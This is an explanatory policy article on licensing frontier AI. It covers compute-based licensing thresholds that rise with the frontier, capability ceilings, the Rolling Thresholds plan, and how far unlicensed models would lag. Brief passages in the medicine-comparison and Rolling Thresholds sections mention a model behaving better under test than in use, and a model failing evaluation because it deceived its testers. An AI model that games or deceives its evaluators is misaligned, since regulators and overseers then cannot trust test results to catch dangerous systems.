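# Rising licensing thresholds for AI, and how far unlicensed models would lag behind

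## Licences, thresholds and measures of AI capability

Frontier AI models are the most capable in existence at a given time. Under proposals to license them, a developer would need a government's permission before training or releasing a model above a set level of capability, called the licensing threshold. Some proposals would raise the threshold as the technology advances, so regulators would deal with only a few leading companies and everyone else could build weaker models without permission. The weaker models would improve too, reaching each level of capability some time after the licensed ones. The idea of licensing frontier AI took shape in 2023 and so far exists mostly in white papers, company statements and bills.

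### How a licence differs from other rules

A company applying for a licence must show that it meets certain conditions, and may not go ahead until an official agrees. Aviation, power generation, drug manufacturing and banking all require such licences. In these industries, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a company gets approval first, reports regularly to the government afterwards, and follows rules that make the activity safer. For AI, the paper suggests conditions such as protecting a model from theft and assessing the risks before a new training run starts.

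Milder tools than licensing do not require a developer to get permission. Registration requires it to tell the government who it is and what it is building. A disclosure duty, the core of the frontier AI laws that some US states have passed, requires it to hand over or publish certain facts, such as how it tests for severe risks, but disclosure alone gives officials no power to stop it. Liability applies after someone has been harmed and sues, and a court makes the company pay. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024), by a policy analyst at the RAND Corporation, traces support for licensing to a worry that some harms from advanced AI would be too severe for rules that apply only after the harm has happened.

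*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) gives a tighter definition. It uses the term "approval regulation" for the method of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale. Under approval regulation, the regulator makes a firm run tests, then uses the results to decide whether the firm may proceed. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI was not approval regulation, because it made developers report some test results to the government but gave the government no power to stop them from proceeding based on those results.

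A government could require a licence at several points. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a frontier model in them and another to let customers use it. Requiring a licence only for release would be closest to how governments license medicines, but Anderljung and colleagues doubt that it would be enough. Thieves can take a model before its release, and a company may not intend to release a model if it would rather sell what the model invents.

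### Where the idea came from

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators that the government might combine licensing and testing requirements for models "above a threshold of capabilities" (The Washington Times, 2023). He was firmer elsewhere in the hearing, saying he would form an agency that licenses any effort above "a certain scale of capabilities" and can take the licence away (Understanding AI, *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*).

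Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed that an international authority, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, inspect and audit AI projects above some threshold of capability or of resources such as computing power. It said that companies and open-source projects below "a significant capability threshold" should be free of "burdensome mechanisms like licenses or audits". OpenAI argued that AI systems at the time carried risks comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that holding them to the same standards as far more powerful systems would draw attention away from the latter.

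OpenAI's *Comment on NTIA AI Accountability Policy*, submitted to a US government agency in June 2023, suggested a licence for creating models "likely to prove more capable than models previously shown to be safe". Each time a stronger model was shown to be safe, the level of capability below which developers need no licence would rise.

Anderljung and colleagues made the fullest case for licensing in 2023. The 24 authors came from universities, policy institutes, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, and not all of them endorsed every claim. They treated licensing as the strictest of several options, fit only for the highest-risk work, and thought that imposing it on the models of 2023 might burden developers out of proportion to the danger. They also warned that licensing could concentrate power in the licensed companies, that a regulator dependent on industry for its expertise could end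 up serving industry, and that developers could move to countries with laxer rules.

Campaigners soon worked the idea up into schemes with numbers in them. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, an undated brief from after the AI safety summit of 2024, proposes three licences, which it calls tiers although they correspond to activities and not to levels of capability:

- A training licence covers any model that takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train. FLOP are floating-point operations, the individual sums that a computer performs.
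- A compute licence covers data centres that can perform more than 10¹⁷ such operations per second.
- An application licence covers developers who build on a licensed model, with automatic approval where they do not make it significantly more capable.

A data centre running exactly at the second limit, 10¹⁷ operations per second, would need 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, to reach the first limit of 10²⁵ operations. The compute licence therefore covers data centres much slower than anyone would choose for a training run of that size.

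ControlAI's brief also prohibits models of any size from doing certain things, such as surpassing human intelligence in general tasks. A ban like this is a capability ceiling, a level that no developer may exceed for the time being, even with a licence. It differs from a licensing threshold, which only determines who has to apply for a licence.

Some positions have changed since these proposals were made. OpenAI supported a licence in 2023, but its *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), published in June, proposes compulsory government evaluation of the most capable models before release, with an evaluator whose role is "not to approve or block deployments". If the evaluator misses its deadline, the company may release the model anyway. Some legislators have moved towards licensing, in two bills that have not become law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026)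 reports that the MONITOR Act, introduced in the Senate in December 2026, would require approval before the release of any advanced model. *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) describes the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would require permits for work on "advanced" AI and set a rolling threshold that officials could adjust as the technology advances.

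### Why the line usually runs through computing power

Each of these schemes needs a threshold, because requiring a licence for every AI model would overwhelm any regulator with applications for student projects and weather-forecasting models. Capability is the natural thing to measure, since it is what makes a model dangerous. But a licence to train has to be granted before training, when there is no model to test.

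Researchers can only partly predict what a model will be able to do from the resources that go into it. They have found regular relations, called scaling laws, between those resources and the model's error on its training task, which for a language model is predicting the next word. Anderljung and colleagues point out that this error is an unreliable guide to how well a model will do a particular job, and that some skills seem to appear abruptly. Other researchers attribute the abruptness to the scoring method, because performance appears to jump when only exactly right answers count but rises steadily when near misses get credit. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing score is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which partial-credit score would predict it. Testing the finished model doesn't permanently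 establish what it can do either, because users later find prompts, tools and extra training that improve its performance.

Drafters therefore use a proxy that a regulator can check in advance and that tends to rise with capability. The usual proxy is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in FLOP. Anderljung and colleagues suggest 10²⁶ FLOP as a possible threshold, with a blanket exemption for developers below it. At 2023 prices, a training run of that size cost roughly $100 million or more in compute alone. The measure is simple and objective, developers know it from their own plans, and companies that exceed the threshold can afford to comply. A scheme could also combine several proxies, such as compute, money spent and forecasts of capability, and require only a short form for plainly harmless systems.

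Counting FLOP misses improvements in methods. Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability a unit of training compute yields. If a new method reaches last year's result with a third of the operations, algorithmic efficiency has tripled. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so 10²⁵ FLOP with the new method is equivalent to 3 × 10²⁵ with the old one. A fixed threshold stays at one value until someone changes it. If it counts raw FLOP, the models beneath it get more capable every year as algorithmic efficiency improves.

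Anderljung and colleagues suggest two ways to adjust a fixed compute threshold. The first would lower it by a formula as newer models do better on standard tests, much as some sums in US law follow the consumer price index. With the tripling above, a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after a year to catch the same capability. The second would exempt any model likely to perform worse than the best one already shown to lack dangerous capabilities, so the threshold would rise as better models were shown to lack them. Anderljung and colleagues caution that a new model may use less compute than the model already tested and still surpass it through a better algorithm or better data, so a regulator cannot easily tell from the plans whether the new model will qualify for the exemption.

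A frontier-relative threshold stays a set distance below the most capable models and rises whenever they improve. Unlike the threshold OpenAI described in 2023, it rises even if no one has shown the newly exempt models to be safe.

### Measuring models once they exist

Some measures capture the capability of finished models better than FLOP does. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines results on many benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) into a single score. It can place a model tested only in mathematics and a model tested only in coding on the same scale, provided that enough other models have been tested on both. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. For example, a model with a two-hour time horizon succeeds on about half of the tasks that take such a person two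 hours.

Given a measure of capability, the distance between licensed and unlicensed models can be expressed in two ways. The capability gap is how much better the best licensed model is than the best unlicensed model on the same day, for example a time horizon of sixteen hours against one of four. The lag is how long an unlicensed model takes to reach a given level after a licensed model has reached it. No licences existed in 2020, but the lag between rival developers can be measured in the same way. OpenAI announced its language model GPT-3 in May of that year, and by December, according to evidence cited by Anderljung and colleagues, DeepMind had built Gopher, which did better on a wide range of benchmarks. By that measure, DeepMind was at most about seven months behind.

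Followers can avoid repeating some of the leaders' work by using open-weight models and distillation. An open-weight model, such as Meta's later Llama models, is one whose parameters (the numbers set by training) anyone can download and run. Meta released the first Llama model in February 2023 only to researchers who applied for it, but within a week users had posted its parameters on several websites, against Meta's terms. Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In March 2023, researchers at Stanford trained Llama on sample answers from an OpenAI model to produce Alpaca, an imitation of ChatGPT, for less than $600. Later research suggested that this method does not match the larger model's capabilities, so the $600 probably paid for only a partial copy.

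Open weights also complicate a compute threshold, because someone can download a model trained with compute just below the threshold and train it further until the total exceeds it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest some minimal rules for the open release of models within one or two orders of magnitude of the threshold.

### Where medicines are a poor model

The psychologist Gary Marcus asked Congress in 2023 for an FDA-like regime for AI, and others have taken up the comparison. Carpenter and Ezell checked it against what drug approval relies on. A drug's molecule is the same in every trial and every pill, so the experience of thousands of patients adds up to evidence about one thing. An AI model keeps changing, and a customer who trains it further or connects it to new tools may alter its risks. The regulator then has to decide whether the altered model is a new product, and the customer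 may have neither the expertise nor the access to test it properly.

The risks of AI are also harder to specify than those of drugs. Doctors have long measured the liver damage that drugs cause, so the designers of a trial know to test for it. Nobody can give a probability for many of the harms AI might cause, and there are others that nobody has thought of. Carpenter and Ezell compare red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to expose its flaws, with the stress tests that banks undergo. The stress tests that regulators ran before the 2008 financial crisis did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better under test than in use. Even a model that fails its evaluation remains a risk, unlike a failed drug left on a shelf, because somebody could steal the file.

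Even the FDA struggles to get companies to complete the studies they have committed to. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the agency approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled 26 of their 85 commitments to run further studies. US agencies employ over 60,000 bank examiners, far more people than oversee AI developers.

Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best when there are few firms to watch. The cost of frontier training tends to limit their number, while better algorithms and cheap modification tend to increase it. A threshold that rises with the frontier would keep the number small by design, but it would not make the risks easier to measure, and that difficulty is the more serious of the two objections. They say these objections do not prove that approval regulation is impossible for AI. US drug regulation developed in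 stages: the 1906 law gave no veto over new medicines, review before sale came in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness was required only in 1962. They caution, however, that the worst AI harms might leave no chance to learn from them.

### Three kinds of unlicensed model

An unlicensed model is one whose developer holds no licence, and that can come about in three ways.

A developer may be exempt because its model is below the licensing threshold. In that case, the legislator partly determines how far the model lags behind the frontier, since the developer must apply for a licence to exceed the threshold, and a higher threshold lets exempt models come closer to the frontier.

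An unlicensed developer may also be abroad, beyond the law's reach. How far its models lag depends on its chips, money and skill, and on what it can copy, but not directly on where the licensing threshold is set. Anderljung and colleagues suggest applying the rules to any model that people inside a country can use, because few people would emigrate to get a different model and companies want their business. This gives a government some control over foreign companies that sell a service, but much less over model files that anyone can download.

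In the third case, a developer within the law's reach breaks it by secretly training a model above the licensing threshold. Carpenter and Ezell note that frontier training takes so much hardware that the owners of large data centres may notice it. Rising algorithmic efficiency weakens this check, because the same capability needs fewer chips each year. A thief who runs a stolen copy of a licensed model also breaks the law, but has no lag in capability behind that model.

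A rising licensing threshold deliberately allows the models it exempts, and regulators have to tolerate some other unlicensed models too. If these models trail the frontier by years, governments and defenders have that long to prepare, but if the lag is only weeks, they have hardly any time. Critics object that even with a lag of years, licensing only provides a delay. The case for such a threshold therefore depends on whom it covers as it rises and how far behind everyone else would be.

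## How a rising threshold keeps regulators on the leading developers

The biggest training runs grow so fast that a fixed compute threshold soon covers far more models than its drafters intended. Heim and Koessler (2024) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives a doubling time of about six months, which is the same rate. If the threshold rises at that rate, the regulator deals with roughly the same small group of companies each year, and developers who fall behind stop needing licences.

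### A worked example

Suppose the largest training run takes 100 units of compute and any run above 10 units needs a licence. If the largest run grows fourfold a year, after three years it takes 100 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 6,400 units. A threshold still at 10 units is then 640 times smaller than the largest run. A frontier-relative threshold, kept at one tenth of the largest run, has risen to 640 units.

The table follows five invented developers through those three years.

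| Developer | Largest run at the start | Yearly growth | Largest run after three years | Licence needed if the threshold is still 10? | Licence needed if the threshold is 640? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | ×4 | 6,400 | Yes | Yes |
| B | 40 | ×4 | 2,560 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 12 | ×2 | 96 | Yes | No |
| D | 3 | ×3 | 81 | Yes | No |
| E | 0.5 | ×4 | 32 | Yes | No |

At the start, A, B and C need licences. Under the fixed threshold, D also needs one in the second year and E in the third, so the regulator's caseload grows from three developers to five. Neither D nor E has gained on A, and D has dropped from 3% of A's compute to a little over 1%, but a fixed threshold depends only on the absolute size of a developer's runs. Under the frontier-relative threshold, the caseload shrinks to A and B. C no longer needs a licence because its runs have only doubled each year while A's have quadrupled.

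C's latest model took 96 units, almost as many as the world's largest model took at the start, and C could use up to 640 without a licence. So the rising threshold keeps the caseload manageable by exempting models that would have needed a licence three years earlier.

Regulators' caseload could be very small. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes 10²⁶ FLOP as a common threshold for extra scrutiny, which governments intend to raise so that it affects only a few systems. According to the paper, only a few companies are likely to be capable of frontier training runs for some years, and they are likely to carry them out only once or twice a year.

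### How many models would need a licence

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models above various training compute thresholds through the end of 2028. They projected how much compute developers would use for training each year, divided it among models of different sizes based on past patterns, and counted the models above each threshold. Their 90% confidence intervals for the end of 2028 are 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 45 to 148 above 10²⁶. They forecast that the number of new models exceeding each of these fixed thresholds will grow every year.

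The number of models covered is forecast to stay much flatter under a frontier-relative threshold than under a fixed one. A threshold that covers every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run to date would capture 14 to 16 new models a year from 2025 to 2028, according to the median forecast. A regulator with enough staff for this year's models would have about enough for next year's.

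Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), published a month later, gives less reason to expect that stability. Epoch projected the size of the largest training run from investment, chip prices and the length of training runs, then distributed the other models below it according to the pattern since 2010. Its median projection is about 10 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2026, 30 by the start of 2027, 80 by 2028 and more than 200 by 2030. For models above one tenth of the largest run, the threshold in the worked example, the median projection is 11 in 2030. But that figure falls to 3 if only one or two developers keep investing heavily, and rises to 56 if investment booms and spreads widely. A frontier-relative formula fixes how far the threshold sits below the leader, but the number of companies above the threshold still depends on how many can afford to compete.

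Epoch AI lists 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the newest from mid-2025, and could not rule out another 22. To reach the bottom of Kumar and Manning's forecast range for that threshold, developers would have to add 70 models between mid-2025 and the end of 2028, or 20 a year. They produced the first 33 in a little over two years after the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, about 15 a year, so a modest acceleration would be enough. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April 2026 that tens of models would probably pass 10²⁵ FLOP in the following months, which fits the forecast comfortably.

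The forecast for 10²⁶ is harder to check because Epoch's list has only two models above that level, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, and Epoch labels its figure for Claude Opus 4 speculative. To reach even the low end of the forecast, 45 models by the end of 2028, developers would have to add 43 more from mid-2025 on, or about 12 a year.

Epoch's list also allows a rough comparison of the two kinds of threshold. Its 33 models come from 12 developers, including Saudi Aramco, the French company Mistral and the start-up Inflection. All 12 would have needed a training licence under ControlAI's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. A threshold at one tenth of the largest run on the list, Grok-3's 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, would have covered only five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. These five trained the only six models, of the 25 with a compute estimate, that exceed 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.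 The eight models without an estimate are all from Google and OpenAI, so they add no further company.

The count of five depends heavily on the figure for Grok-3, though. Without Grok-3, the largest run on the list would be Claude Opus 4's estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶, the threshold would drop to 1.5 × 10²⁵, and nine developers would need licences. Where Epoch infers compute from benchmark results, its estimates are off by a factor of 2.2 on average. A regulator could demand exact figures from licensed companies, but it would first have to know which company had the largest run.

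### Three ways to raise the threshold

A legislature could write the increases into law in advance, for instance by multiplying the threshold by four every January. Developers would then know years ahead whether they would need a licence. In the worked example, this schedule also takes the threshold from 10 to 640 in three years, because the legislature guessed the growth rate correctly. If the largest run then stalled at 6,400 units, the threshold would reach 2,560 after one more year and 10,240 after two, and nobody would need a licence. If the largest run instead jumped to 64,000 in a single year, it would be 25 times the threshold, and companies far behind the leader would still need a licence.

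The usual alternative is a fixed number that officials revise from time to time. The EU's AI Act and President Biden's 2023 executive order both took this approach, and Heim and Koessler thought officials under the US order should check at least every couple of months whether the number needed changing. AI:FAR's *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint*, from a research programme at the University of Cambridge, combines regular revision by a national regulator with a ban on unlicensed training of high-risk models. After a jump, officials can sensibly leave the threshold where it is while they test the new model, and during a stall they don't need to do anything. This assumes that they act in time and for the right reasons. Bertuzzi (2025), *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that France and Germany were pressing for a higher EU threshold to ease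 the burden on their own firms. Nine months later, in April 2026, the European Commission still had not committed to an update. When compute is growing fourfold a year, the largest run grows about 2.8-fold during a nine-month delay.

An automatic rule raises the threshold without anyone having to decide to raise it. Heim and Koessler give the example of a threshold set one order of magnitude below the compute of the highest-compute model at any time. Distance from the frontier can also be defined by rank or by time. Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* labels a model "frontier" if it was among the top ten by training compute when it came out. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses a period of 12 months, but concedes that time-based thresholds have problems and that any legal version must be open to revision.

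These definitions agree only while progress keeps a steady pace. At fourfold growth a year, a factor of ten takes about 20 months, and 12 months brings a factor of four. If growth slowed to twofold a year, a factor of ten would take more than three years, and 12 months would bring only a factor of two. A rank rule keeps the number of covered models constant, but a company that released several very large models in a row could push its rivals out of the top ten and so out of the licensing system.

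A sudden jump in frontier compute is awkward for any rule that measures distance in compute. Suppose A follows its 6,400-unit model with one of 64,000. The threshold rises at once from 640 to 6,400, and B, at 2,560, no longer needs a licence, although its model is no less capable. The regulator loses its licensing power over the second-largest developer just when it has an unfamiliar new model to examine. If the frontier stalls instead, the threshold stops rising and the followers catch up with it. If C, D and E kept up their earlier growth, they would all pass 640 within three years, and five developers would again need licences. A threshold that rose on a fixed schedule would have kept rising through the stall until no developer needed a licence.

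Secrecy makes the automatic rule harder to run. If regulators publish a threshold set at one tenth of the leader's compute, anyone can calculate how much the leader used, which companies often treat as confidential. A leader that hides its largest run keeps the threshold too low for everyone else. Heim and Koessler conclude that regulators should be able to adjust even an automatic threshold. One useful adjustment would be to wait, say, six months after a record run before raising the threshold, so that officials could test the new model before losing authority over older ones.

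### When the threshold passes a licensed model

Licences carry continuing duties, such as protecting the model's parameters from theft and reporting serious incidents. Once the threshold has risen above a licensed model, legislators have to decide whether its developer must still fulfil those duties.

Keeping these duties is unfair in one obvious way. A company that built a 100-unit model in the first year of the worked example would still have to guard it and file reports in the fourth, while a newcomer could build the same model, or one six times larger, with no duties. But if the duties end, the company may stop guarding the model or publish its parameters for anyone to download. A regulator that later discovers a danger can lower the threshold again, but it cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

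Under the EU's AI Act, as Heim and Koessler describe it, a provider whose model is above the compute threshold can drop the extra evaluations and precautionary security if it shows that the model poses no systemic risk. Under a frontier-relative threshold, by contrast, the duties would lapse because another developer had built a bigger model. A legislator could combine the two approaches by letting routine reporting end automatically but keeping the security duties until tests had shown the model to be harmless.

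### Reasons to move the threshold up or down

Heim and Koessler regard it as an open question whether the threshold should rise or fall. They argue that regulators impose duties on large models because those models might be dangerous. If testing shows that models of a certain size pose little risk, the threshold should go up so that regulators can concentrate on models they understand less well. It could also go up if society gets better at defending itself, because a model with the same abilities would then do less damage.

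The falling cost of training is another reason to raise the threshold. As chips get cheaper and algorithms improve, start-ups and academics can afford training runs that only the largest companies could manage before. If the threshold stays fixed, they all acquire legal duties, and the regulator has to supervise them.

A threshold meant to keep covering the same level of capability would instead have to fall as fast as algorithmic efficiency improves. Heim and Koessler treat that pace as the fastest the threshold may need to fall, since better defences could offset part of the change. A growing number of capable attackers, or a society that adapts too slowly, would strengthen the case for a low threshold.

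Better algorithms are therefore a reason to lower the threshold, because they make small models more dangerous, and also a reason to raise it, because they bring many more developers above it. Cheaper chips let more people afford to train a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, but they don't change what that model can do. Heim and Koessler accept that a regulator might raise the threshold for this reason, but they say it would be accepting more risk in exchange for lower costs.

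A frontier-relative rule depends only on the size of the largest training run, not on any of these things. Its justification therefore has to be the cost of supervision, or separate evidence that models well behind the frontier are safe enough.

It also matters how far from the frontier the threshold starts. In 2024, Heim and Koessler divided models into three groups: above the existing frontier (10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations), at the frontier (10²⁵ to 10²⁶), and below it (10²⁴ to 10²⁵). A threshold above the frontier applies only to models bigger than any yet built, whose abilities are the hardest to predict, and it can exclude existing models that are dangerous. A threshold below the frontier provides a margin of safety but burdens many harmless models. The one-tenth rule in the worked example corresponds to a threshold at the frontier.

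The argument so far uses compute as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. They think compute alone should generally not determine what safety measures a company must take, because it is too crude a guide to risk. A licensing scheme can follow this principle if crossing the threshold only requires a company to apply, and test results decide whether it gets the licence. Heim and Koessler are more willing to base firm duties directly on compute when the threshold is high enough to affect only a handful of well-resourced companies.

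### Thresholds, ceilings and the Rolling Thresholds plan

The same number can serve as a licensing threshold or a capability ceiling. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a decision rule under which those who exceed a value, such as 10²⁶ FLOP, face more scrutiny. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (2025), a compute threshold marks the point at which development should pause. The paper argues that better algorithms would soon make any fixed value obsolete and that regulators need the power to change it quickly. Better algorithms are a reason to lower a ceiling, because they could let developers reach forbidden capabilities with a permitted amount of compute.

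A ceiling can also rise. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for "common limits" that companies would adopt voluntarily. A company would not cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a set milestone. Progress in oversight would therefore raise the ceiling, whereas progress in capability raises a frontier-relative licensing threshold.

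*Rolling Thresholds for AGI Scaling Regulation*, an online essay, puts a ceiling and a licensing threshold into one plan and moves both upwards together. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work.) All the companies at the frontier would follow one calendar:

- Before training, each company registers a plan that predicts how its model will behave and states when it would halt the run.
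- On 1 January the regulator raises the maximum permitted size of a training run, and the registered runs may begin.
- The regulator treats all models submitted by 30 June as if they had arrived together. It runs its own tests, some of them perhaps secret, and rival companies may get limited access to look for unsafe behaviour.
- On 31 December the models that passed may go on sale, with few restrictions on how customers use them. Safety researchers spend the next year studying them and designing new tests.

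If no model of the new size passes, the regulator postpones the next increase until one does. Models two or three generations behind are free of oversight, and anyone may train them.

The maximum size is a ceiling that even a company in perfect standing may not exceed. The boundary two or three generations back works as a licensing threshold, though it isn't called one. At one generation a year, developers without approval could build what the leaders were building two or three years earlier.

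The common calendar is meant to remove the incentive to rush. A company that finishes its training run in February gets approval on the same day as one that finishes in June, so it gains nothing by skipping safety work to save a few months. The essay also argues that tests designed on one generation of models should still work on the next if progress is fairly smooth. To get foreign companies to comply, the proposal relies on their wish to sell in the United States and on export controls on advanced chips.

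The essay acknowledges several weaknesses in the plan. Developers can improve a model after training, or let it use more compute when it answers, and neither would show up in the size of the training run. The plan also does not directly regulate dangerous behaviour during training, or models that use far less compute than frontier models. One commenter on the essay worried that if better algorithms suddenly let a company do the same tasks with 10 to 100 times less compute, it would be tempted to push ahead and use the result internally without submitting it for approval. The same commenter expected that, as AI approached superhuman ability, the regulator would find every model at least somewhat dangerous and so impose an unlimited pause.

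The plan also has a gap in how it treats models that fail their tests. Automatic deregulation is meant to protect companies from a hostile regulator, because the worst they can suffer is delay. But suppose two companies submit models of the same size, and one passes while the other fails because it deceived its testers. The model that passed allows the next increase in the threshold to go ahead. After two or three more generations, models of that size are free of oversight, and the developer of the failed model may train it again and release it without having fixed anything. To close this gap, the regulator would need the power to keep a failed model under oversight, and the company would then face something worse than delay.

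While a ceiling stops the leading developers from advancing, a threshold set relative to the frontier also stops rising. Other developers then catch up with the threshold, as they would in any other stall, so the regulator should expect more licence applications.

### Would licensing entrench the largest companies?

The best-known objection to licensing is that it protects the companies that already lead. Howard (2023), in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, argues that newcomers would need permission before they could build a model as good as the best existing ones, and that the licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world. Tom Wheeler chaired the US Federal Communications Commission, which oversaw more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum, from 2013 to 2017. Legislators had intended broadcasting licences to promote competition and a diversity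 of voices as well as to prevent interference, but Wheeler writes in Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) that industry pressure eroded those conditions until the licences mainly protected their holders. Even Senator Josh Hawley, who had called for a licensing regime, told Axios (2023) that one only major corporations could comply with would defeat the purpose.

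Defenders of rising thresholds reply that small firms would never have to apply. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* argues that if the threshold rises slowly, only a handful of the largest developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to comply. Testing every new model, whatever its size, for dangerous capabilities would cost start-ups far more. The article proposes raising the threshold after each generation that turns out to be harmless, but leaves open whether it should rise or fall in the long run.

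This reply is convincing on costs. If a licence application costs $5 million, it adds 5% to the cost of a $100 million training run. For a start-up with a training budget of $1 million, the application would cost five times the budget, but the start-up would not need a licence under a threshold anywhere near the frontier. Epoch's list also supports the reply, since Aramco, Mistral and Inflection needed licences under the fixed threshold but not under the frontier-relative one.

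Wheeler's comparison with radio is also weak in one respect. A spectrum licence has to exclude others because two stations cannot broadcast on the same frequency in the same place, but a government can license any number of AI developers that meet its conditions. His account of licensees gaining political influence and using it to reshape the rules still applies to AI, and a regulator that deals with only five companies, and depends on them for information, seems especially exposed to that influence. A rising threshold also worsens another problem Wheeler raises. Licensing only the biggest models does nothing about freely available smaller ones, which he compares to pirate radio stations, weaker than licensed stations but good enough to cause trouble.

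A small firm avoids the cost of a licence only while it is well behind, however, so the exemption does not give it a way to catch up. In the worked example, a start-up must apply once its runs pass 640 units, when the leader's are at 6,400, so it faces the delay and uncertainty of an application just as it starts to compete. If approval took six months and compute kept growing fourfold a year, the leader's runs would double in size while the start-up waited. The Rolling Thresholds calendar lessens this handicap because established companies wait for the same date, but a newcomer that missed the June deadline would still have to queue.

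Most of the leaders' advantage does not come from licences. Howard points out that a company with full access to a powerful model can inspect it, modify it and use it to build the next one, while customers get only a restricted service. He expected this to make the big companies bigger with or without regulation, and thought licensing would do more harm by adding to the effect. In 2023 that was largely a prediction, but by 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* described AI systems as increasingly used to build their own successors.

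Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute, so other companies could still, in principle, assemble enough for a frontier run. Epoch also thought that the leading developers might take a much larger share within a few years, which a licensing threshold, fixed or rising, would not prevent. A ceiling would help the followers more, because they could keep growing while the leaders waited. The Rolling Thresholds essay acknowledges that the plan does not cement the current leaders' advantage.

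A small firm under a frontier-relative threshold can increase its compute fourfold every year without ever applying for a licence. But while it stays exempt, its largest training run cannot exceed a tenth of the leader's.

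## What the threshold measures, and how laws set and change it

The rising thresholds described so far count training compute, so they follow the frontier only if the most capable models are also those trained with the most compute. Figures Anthropic published in December 2026 contradict this assumption. Legislators could instead measure a developer's budget, how well a raw model predicts text, or how well a finished model does on tests. These measures become available at different times, and companies can evade them in different ways.

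### Training compute

A developer can estimate training compute before a run begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, adds that compute tracks performance more closely than other technical inputs, such as parameter count, and is difficult to manipulate. But compute is only a proxy for capability, which is only a proxy for risk. The paper cites Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

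Which compute counts toward a threshold has also become open to dispute. When lawmakers first wrote compute thresholds, developers were thought to use about 99% of a model's training compute for pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text. They have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards the model for, say, solving problems or writing working code. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports industry estimates that the later stages take 10% to 20% of the total. If a model's pretraining takes 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the later stages make up 20% of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The model then exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP only if the law counts the later stages.

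Ball and Ramakrishnan list other questions that a law would have to settle. Developers train models partly on text written by other models, and the law could count or exclude the computing used to write that text. If a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, the developer repeats some operations, which the law could count once or twice. If models come to learn continuously while customers use them, every use might count as training. Lawmakers could answer all of these questions, but Ball and Ramakrishnan expect states to answer them differently, and companies to arrange their training to stay just below the threshold.

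Companies can also obtain a capable model without a large training run. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, points to distillation and several ways of shrinking an existing model, all of which keep much of the larger model's ability at a fraction of its cost. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have partly addressed this by covering anyone who further trained a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million. But distilling or shrinking a model can take far less than that.

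### Frontier models below 10²⁶ FLOP

On 4 December 2026, Kaplan disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. He wrote that algorithmic progress has driven most of the growth in capabilities in recent years, although compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, said the same day that outsiders generally overestimate how much compute Claude models take, and that some had used well under 10²⁶ FLOP (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning (backslashN, *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), so Anthropic did not get below the threshold by leaving out the later stages of training.

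Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, noted that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train.

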